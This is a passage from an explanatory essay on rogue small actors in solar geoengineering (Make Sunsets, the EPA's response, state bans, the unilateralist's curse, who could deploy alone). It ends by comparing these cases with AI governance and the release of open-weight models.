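Even people who wanted tighter rules disliked this approach. Hester told SRM360 that the Clean Air Act "doesn't squarely apply" and offers no clear way to regulate the launches. He added that NOAA could have asked for the same information under the reporting law. Daniele Visioni, a climate scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that some American coal plants emit more than 20 tons of sulfate a day. Such a plant emits more in ten minutes than Make Sunsets had released in total by then. Jennie Stephens, a professor of climate justice at Maynooth University in Ireland, thought climate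 denial probably motivated the EPA more than concern about solar geoengineering did, but she believed the technology's dangers were real.

Iseman called the letter "obvious political theater", coming the same week the EPA relaxed rules for coal plants. He told SRM360 that the largest balloon so far had held 3.1 kg of sulfur dioxide, less than a cross-country flight emits, but that same month he told Inside Climate News that the largest had held under 2 kg. He also cited an EPA threshold of 100 tons a year, below which sulfur dioxide emissions count as minimal.

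The threshold comes from a rule about federal projects, so it doesn't determine whether the Act applies to a private company. Iseman is still right about air quality, because sulfur dioxide harms people when they breathe it near the ground, and a few kilograms released 23 km up will not affect anyone's lungs. His comparison with an airliner doesn't address the objection about permission, though the Clean Air Act also has few provisions relevant to it.

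The company replied to the letter that it had released about 0.1 tons. EPA's *Government Action*, a web page put up in July 2025, called this "an extraordinarily low amount". The EPA was still reviewing whether it had authority to halt the launches, especially if they grew significantly, or whether Congress would have to grant that authority or another agency would have to take the lead. The page was one of several that the EPA published while conspiracy theorists were blaming weather control for deadly floods in Texas, according to The Daily Climate's *Zeldin releases EPA data on contrails and solar geoengineering*.

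The review seems to have led to no further action. A year later, Hester and Segall found that the EPA had issued no rules on solar geoengineering, and there are no reports of a fine or an order against Make Sunsets, which kept launching balloons.

### The state bans

State legislators have been more active. Hester and Segall count 133 bills introduced in 38 states since 2023 that would prohibit solar geoengineering, weather modification or both. Most failed, but Tennessee enacted a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida made violations a felony, with fines of up to $100,000, and required public airports to report monthly on aircraft that might carry weather-modification equipment.

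The evidence suggests that the bills were mostly a reaction to the "chemtrails" theory rather than to the balloons, although they began to appear in the year that Make Sunsets became known. Believers think that the condensation trails behind aircraft contain toxic chemicals that the government or some hidden organisation is spraying on purpose. About a tenth of Americans hold this view, according to Hester and Segall.

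Tennessee's law shows the influence of conspiracy theories. The passage quoted in Xataka On's *States Are Moving to Ban Weather Modification, Enshrining Conspiracy Into Law* states that the federal government, or others acting for it, "may conduct geoengineering experiments by intentionally dispersing chemicals". The passage does not mention startups acting on their own. According to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, witnesses cited chemtrails when legislators considered the bill, and a co-sponsor of a similar bill in Kentucky also alluded to them. Harvey (2025), in *Conspiracy theories fuel state efforts to ban geoengineering*, found far-right and anti-vaccine groups among those pushing for bans in dozens of states.

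A White House report on solar geoengineering research, published in 2023 at Congress's request, also helped trigger proposals for state bans. It drew derisive posts on social media and headlines about "manipulating sunlight". From January 2024, Republicans in eight states introduced bills to ban geoengineering, most of them resembling an earlier Rhode Island bill, according to CleanTechnica's *Tennessee bans geoengineering other tales from the far right* (2024).

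Geography is another reason to doubt that the balloons mattered much. Make Sunsets launches from California and Nevada, and none of the three states with bans had a launch to react to. Hester and Segall report that Florida's law has produced no documented violations because the activity it bans had never occurred there. Legal Planet's *The politics of geoengineering are getting stranger* (2025) claimed that "no one is doing solar geoengineering". That is true at any scale that could affect the climate, but it is hard to convince a suspicious legislator of it while a company advertises its launches online.

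The balloons may have contributed slightly to the bans on geoengineering. The Florida bill's sponsor, Ileana Garcia, complained of "a lot of unauthorized activity" that neither the state nor Washington regulated, according to The Daily Climate's *Florida moves to criminalize climate engineering and chemical weather experiments*. Make Sunsets fits that description better than anything else in the United States, although Garcia's remark doesn't name it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* blames misinformation for the bills, but also criticises Make Sunsets for experimenting without public support. Nobody has systematically studied why legislators voted as they did. From what is known, the bills seem to have depended on the chemtrails theory, and the bans would probably have come even without the balloons.

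In the summer of 2026, Rainmaker, a cloud-seeding company, ran tests near Homer, Alaska, that surprised residents and local officials. The tests led the Kenai Peninsula Borough, which includes Homer, to pass an ordinance on 20 October that requires anyone who wants to modify the weather or climate there to disclose their plans and get a permit, or face a fine. Segall, who had proposed state permits with Hester that July, welcomed the ordinance in the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) as the first law of its kind in the world.

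## What the cases show about small actors, and how far it applies to AI

### The unilateralist's curse

Russ George and Luke Iseman both went ahead where better-equipped scientists had held back. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this should happen often. They imagine a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some step alone, and each judges it independently. Some will be too optimistic about the step and some too pessimistic. If it is harmful, most may rightly hold back, but it will still happen if one person is optimistic enough to go ahead.

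Suppose each of n actors has a probability p of wrongly deciding to act. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 20 actors each independently have a 5 percent chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 64 percent. With five actors it is 23 percent, and with 100 it is over 99 percent. The risk is especially high for cheap acts because so many people can afford them. If 10,000 people could launch a sulfur balloon and each had a one in 10,000 chance of deciding to, the chance of at least one launch would be 63 percent.

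In the paper's model, the chance p that an actor judges the step worthwhile depends on how harmful the step is and how much people's estimates vary. If the step's true value is one standard deviation below zero, p is about 16 percent. With four such actors, there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one takes the step.

The curse resembles a problem in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Sensible bidders allow for this and bid less. Similarly, someone who finds that nobody else is willing to act should doubt their own estimate of the action's value. Bostrom and his co-authors calculate that, in a simple case, a person who alone has the power to act should go ahead on any positive estimate, but one of four people with that power should wait for an estimate one standard deviation above zero.

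By this reasoning, Iseman should have become more doubtful when he found that nobody else had launched, although not all of the others had independently judged the idea and rejected it. Harvard's researchers wanted to launch but gave up after public opposition, so their inaction is weak evidence of what they thought a small release was worth.

The iron release fits the model less well, because George and the village hoped to make money from it. Self-interest can lead people to act even when they have judged the effects on others correctly. The case also shows a problem with one of the paper's remedies, a majority vote among those able to act. Old Massett voted, but its neighbours, who shared the same ocean, had no say. Bostrom and colleagues ask whether everyone affected should have a vote.

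Their general advice, the "principle of conformity", is that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can share information, adjust their estimates to account for the curse, or defer to the group's decision while still disagreeing with it. Following existing law is often the simplest way to defer. But if each country makes its own law, the most permissive country determines what happens, and the curse recurs between countries. Make Sunsets' move from Mexico to Nevada is a small example.

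Bostrom and his co-authors also raise an objection to their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved, and under the principle a whistleblower like Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, would probably have had to keep quiet. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this concession as a reason to reject the principle. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that in the past the curse may have usefully offset too much deference to authority. Their reply is reasonable, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is how to tell whether an act is harmful. The formula gives the chance of a harmful act only for someone who already knows that the act is harmful.

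### The free-driver problem

Cheap geoengineering could cause problems even if nobody misjudged anything. Cutting emissions is a free-rider problem, because each country is tempted to let the others pay. Solar geoengineering is instead a free-driver problem, because it may be so cheap that whoever wants the most cooling sets the level for everyone. If three countries want 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5°C of cooling, the world gets 1.5°C, since the third can keep adding sulfur and the others have no easy way to remove it. The economist Scott Barrett recognized this reversal of incentives nearly two decades ago, according to Heatmap's *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million*.

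The other countries could still threaten to warm the planet back up. An article from the London School of Economics suggests that this threat of "counter-geoengineering" might deter a free driver and make countries more willing to cooperate.

### Who could change the climate alone

Both arguments matter most if a small actor can change the climate, and with solar geoengineering it probably can't. In *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk*, Halstead (2018) judged the risk of unilateral deployment "overstated", although he thought the technology brought other serious security risks. He argued that published cost estimates were probably far too low, perhaps by a factor of ten. A programme large enough to matter would also be hard to hide and easy to attack, so whoever ran it would need territory and the military strength to defend it, as well as money.

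Horton, Smith and Keith reach a similar conclusion in more detail in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (2025). They ask who could cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century without help, and put the direct cost at tens of billions of dollars a year, which the largest companies and richest individuals could perhaps afford. The obstacle is aircraft, because the job needs a hundred or more planes that can carry heavy loads into the tropical stratosphere, and no such plane exists. Only established aerospace companies could build them, and those companies depend too heavily on their governments to defy them. That leaves ten countries able to do it alone: the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

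They argue that of these ten, only the United States and China could continue despite strong opposition, and that either could stop the other eight. India's large pharmaceutical industry, for example, relies on ingredients from China, which China could stop supplying with little harm to itself. They think no one can know in advance whether the two powers could stop each other.

They support this with three Cold War cases, including nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed by treaty in 1963 to end their own atmospheric tests. France and China refused to join the treaty, but France announced a switch to underground testing in 1974 and China switched in 1980, both under foreign pressure and apparently with American technical help. Three chosen cases cannot establish a general rule, but the nuclear testing case shows that a norm can restrain governments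 that never accepted it. But governments have to care about trade, allies and reputation in ways that Iseman did not.

*Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, Harvard, 2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the climate.

Some researchers think small actors could do more. In 2019, three years before Iseman's first launch, Reynolds and Wagner's *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* considered a future in which campaign groups or individuals fly large numbers of small balloons, perhaps with a government's quiet support. They judged this technically possible and economically feasible, and thought states might find it very costly to control. But SRM360 estimates that 1°C of cooling would require roughly 12 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year. At Make Sunsets' average load, that is about 13 billion balloons a year,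 or 36 million a day. Larger balloons would reduce the number but would be easier for governments to find.

A new way of lifting the material could matter more. *A Planetary Cooling Hose* (2025) proposes pumping it up a hose held aloft in the stratosphere, and estimates that designing and prototyping one would cost tens of millions of dollars. That would put the technique within reach of many governments, hundreds of companies and some rich individuals, although the paper predicts that almost none of them would try. Horton and his co-authors accept that an unforeseen invention could invalidate their list of ten. A hose would weaken their political argument less, because it has to be anchored somewhere, and a government can cut it or put pressure on the host country.

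Their conclusion also applies only to a fast, full-scale programme, which they consider unwise. A country might instead begin with enough sulfur to alter the stratosphere measurably but too little to cause obvious harm abroad. The two superpowers might object less to that, so more countries could start, and starting could itself change what other governments would accept.

*The Geoengineering Put* (2026) describes how weaker countries could also gain influence by threatening to act alone. The countries that suffer most from warming have the strongest incentive to do so, and a credible threat might push others to organise a joint programme first. Most of those countries could not credibly threaten full-scale deployment, but they might be able to credibly threaten to start small.

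### Better-funded companies

Stardust Solutions is a useful test of whether more money changes any of this. Former Israeli government physicists founded the company in 2023, and it has raised $75 million in two rounds, the first of $15 million and the second of $60 million. That total is about 60 times what Make Sunsets had raised by April 2024. Stardust has about 25 staff, including physicists, chemists and mechanical engineers, and is developing its own reflective particle to replace sulfate. It hopes to have the particle, a way to spread it and a monitoring system ready by the end of the decade.

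Even so, Stardust's $75 million is less than 1 percent of one year's cost of a full programme, on Horton and his colleagues' figures. Stardust says it will take part in deployment only under rules led by governments. This promise is voluntary, and the company has not specified which governments or how many would have to agree. But the promise is believable because Stardust depends on governments as customers. Its money has made it more dependent on permission than Make Sunsets, which needs little more than balloons, gas and a few willing buyers.

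Stardust has still broken with the field's informal norms. Shuchi Talati, who advised on Harvard's cancelled experiment, told Heatmap that the company had flouted transparency norms "in their entirety". It had not disclosed what its particle was made of and was seeking a patent first. David Keith, who co-wrote the 2025 study, doubts that any particle is inert in the stratosphere and thinks companies should stay out of the field because they have a product to sell.

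A company like this could have a large effect by supplying a powerful state. Janos Pasztor, a former UN official who advised Stardust, worried about the United States going ahead alone and asked, "Who can stop the U.S. from doing it?" In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) sees states and companies increasingly pursuing these technologies for strategic advantage. A small firm that sells a finished system to a superpower would avoid most of the obstacles that Halstead and Horton describe, but the superpower would then decide whether to use it.

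### Geoengineering as a precedent for AI

Researchers concerned about AI have also studied geoengineering as evidence that people can leave a valuable technology unused. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger published by the research group AI Impacts, estimates that stratospheric aerosols would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. No country has used them. Heninger argues that this is because governments will not deploy the technique without outdoor experiments, and scientists and campaigners have prevented those. Most climate scientists are opposed, which makes funding scarce, and environmental groups fight the few experiments that researchers propose.

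He concludes that preventing research can prevent deployment, and that small groups of advocates can block individual projects. A prestigious scientist can also undo a taboo. Before the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen wrote about geoengineering in 2006, researchers published one or two papers on it a year. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50.

Heninger lists several similarities between geoengineering and advanced AI. In both, the possible benefits far exceed the direct costs, governance is unclear or missing, and a single actor could do something with global consequences. Both are expensive enough to limit the number of actors, but not so expensive that only the largest countries can afford them. Technical progress could let more actors in, although aircraft are not getting cheaper as fast as computers. Work by Horton and his colleagues casts doubt on the claim that a single actor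 could have global effects, at least for geoengineering and for anyone weaker than a superpower.

The case study also states that no outdoor experiments with stratospheric aerosols were taking place. It was published on 30 March 2023, eleven months after Make Sunsets' first launch, which Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* dates to April 2022. The statement is defensible, since Iseman measured almost nothing and his launches were hardly experiments. The launches also don't contradict the main conclusion, that large countries have held back.

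The omission does weaken the lesson about blocking research. Heninger treats publication, experiments and deployment as steps that have to come in that order, but Iseman went straight to selling deployment. Campaigners had leverage over Harvard but not over him, so they stopped the people most likely to learn something while he carried on without being set up to do research. This did little harm because a kilogram of sulfur has almost no effect on the climate. Stopping only the researchers would be a failure if a small actor could use the technology to cause serious damage.

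Korzekwa (2023) argues in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that the risks of earlier technologies mostly grew with the amount in use, so that two nuclear plants are about twice as worrying as one. A single powerful AI system, however, might endanger the whole world, and norms as effective as those on nuclear power would then be inadequate. He also notes that the taboo on geoengineering took hold while the field was small, whereas AI already has a large body of research and many people with careers in it.

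Korzekwa's biggest doubt was whether anyone was strongly tempted by geoengineering. Its benefits would be spread across the world, so no company or country could capture most of them. He expected AI's benefits to be easier to capture, which would make AI more tempting.

### Open-weight models

Heninger and Korzekwa wrote about AI development in general and did not extend the comparison to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy, modify and run. The uncredited points that follow are inferences from the two cases.

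Small actors face different costs in geoengineering and AI. According to Chalmin, in *Geoengineering the Stratosphere*, Make Sunsets offers its patented method royalty-free, but anyone who accepts still has to buy the sulfur and lift it. Training a leading AI model is also expensive, so few companies can release one. Once a company does, everyone else pays only for the download and the computers to run it, so a small actor can gain abilities it could never have paid to develop.

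The unilateralist's curse therefore applies mainly to the developers, because a single release supplies everyone. The closest of Bostrom and colleagues' examples is the publication of a secret. In the late 1970s, four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than publication would.

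How much the release of an open model adds depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. On cybersecurity, the gap in October was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Defenders therefore have a few months to see what a closed model can do and prepare before anyone can download an equally capable one.

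The evidence so far suggests that the risk from misuse grows with quantity more than it depends on a single dangerous system of the kind Korzekwa describes. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. A single release of a more capable open model could change this.

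Releasing a model's weights is also much harder to undo. The iron bloom faded within months, and if Make Sunsets stopped launching, its sulfate would be gone within a few years. A developer that has released weights can take down its download page but cannot delete other people's copies. The developer of a closed model can cut off a user or withdraw the model altogether.

Anyone can see that a developer has published a model, just as satellites could detect the bloom, but it is hard to see what people do with their copies on private computers. Korzekwa points to a similar difficulty at an earlier stage, because a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a nuclear plant is obvious long before it is finished.

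Borders restrict AI models even less than they restricted Make Sunsets, which had to move its launches to another country. Copies of a model can reach dozens of countries within hours, and a ban in one would not remove them from the others. Governments have more influence before a release, because few companies can train a model near the frontier. The open model Raschka ranks highest is Chinese, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trails the closed models by about six months. If the United States and China both opposed such releases, they could probably prevent most of them, but either country alone could do much less. Horton and his colleagues similarly expect that the two countries together could prevent a large sulfur programme.

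Of the cases here, the word "rogue" fits the open release of AI model weights least well. George and Iseman acted against decisions, however weak, that governments had adopted. Publishing model weights is usually lawful, and there is no international moratorium on it or broad consensus against it. A developer that publishes them is taking a side in an ongoing disagreement. Someone who published stolen weights, or a company that released a model after a regulator had forbidden it, would be a closer match.

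There is also a good case for open release. Outside researchers can examine an open model directly, without its developer's permission. Hospitals and companies can run it on their own computers to keep their data private, and people in poorer countries can adapt it to their own languages. Open models keep a few companies from controlling the technology, and defenders can use them too, not only attackers. Keeping models closed does not prevent misuse, as the trade in resold access shows.

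If these benefits outweigh the harm, having many independent developers is an advantage, because at least one of them is more likely to release a good model when the others are too cautious. Bostrom and his co-authors also describe the opposite danger, in which any one member of a group can block something worthwhile. A rule that let any single government or company veto a release would create that danger.
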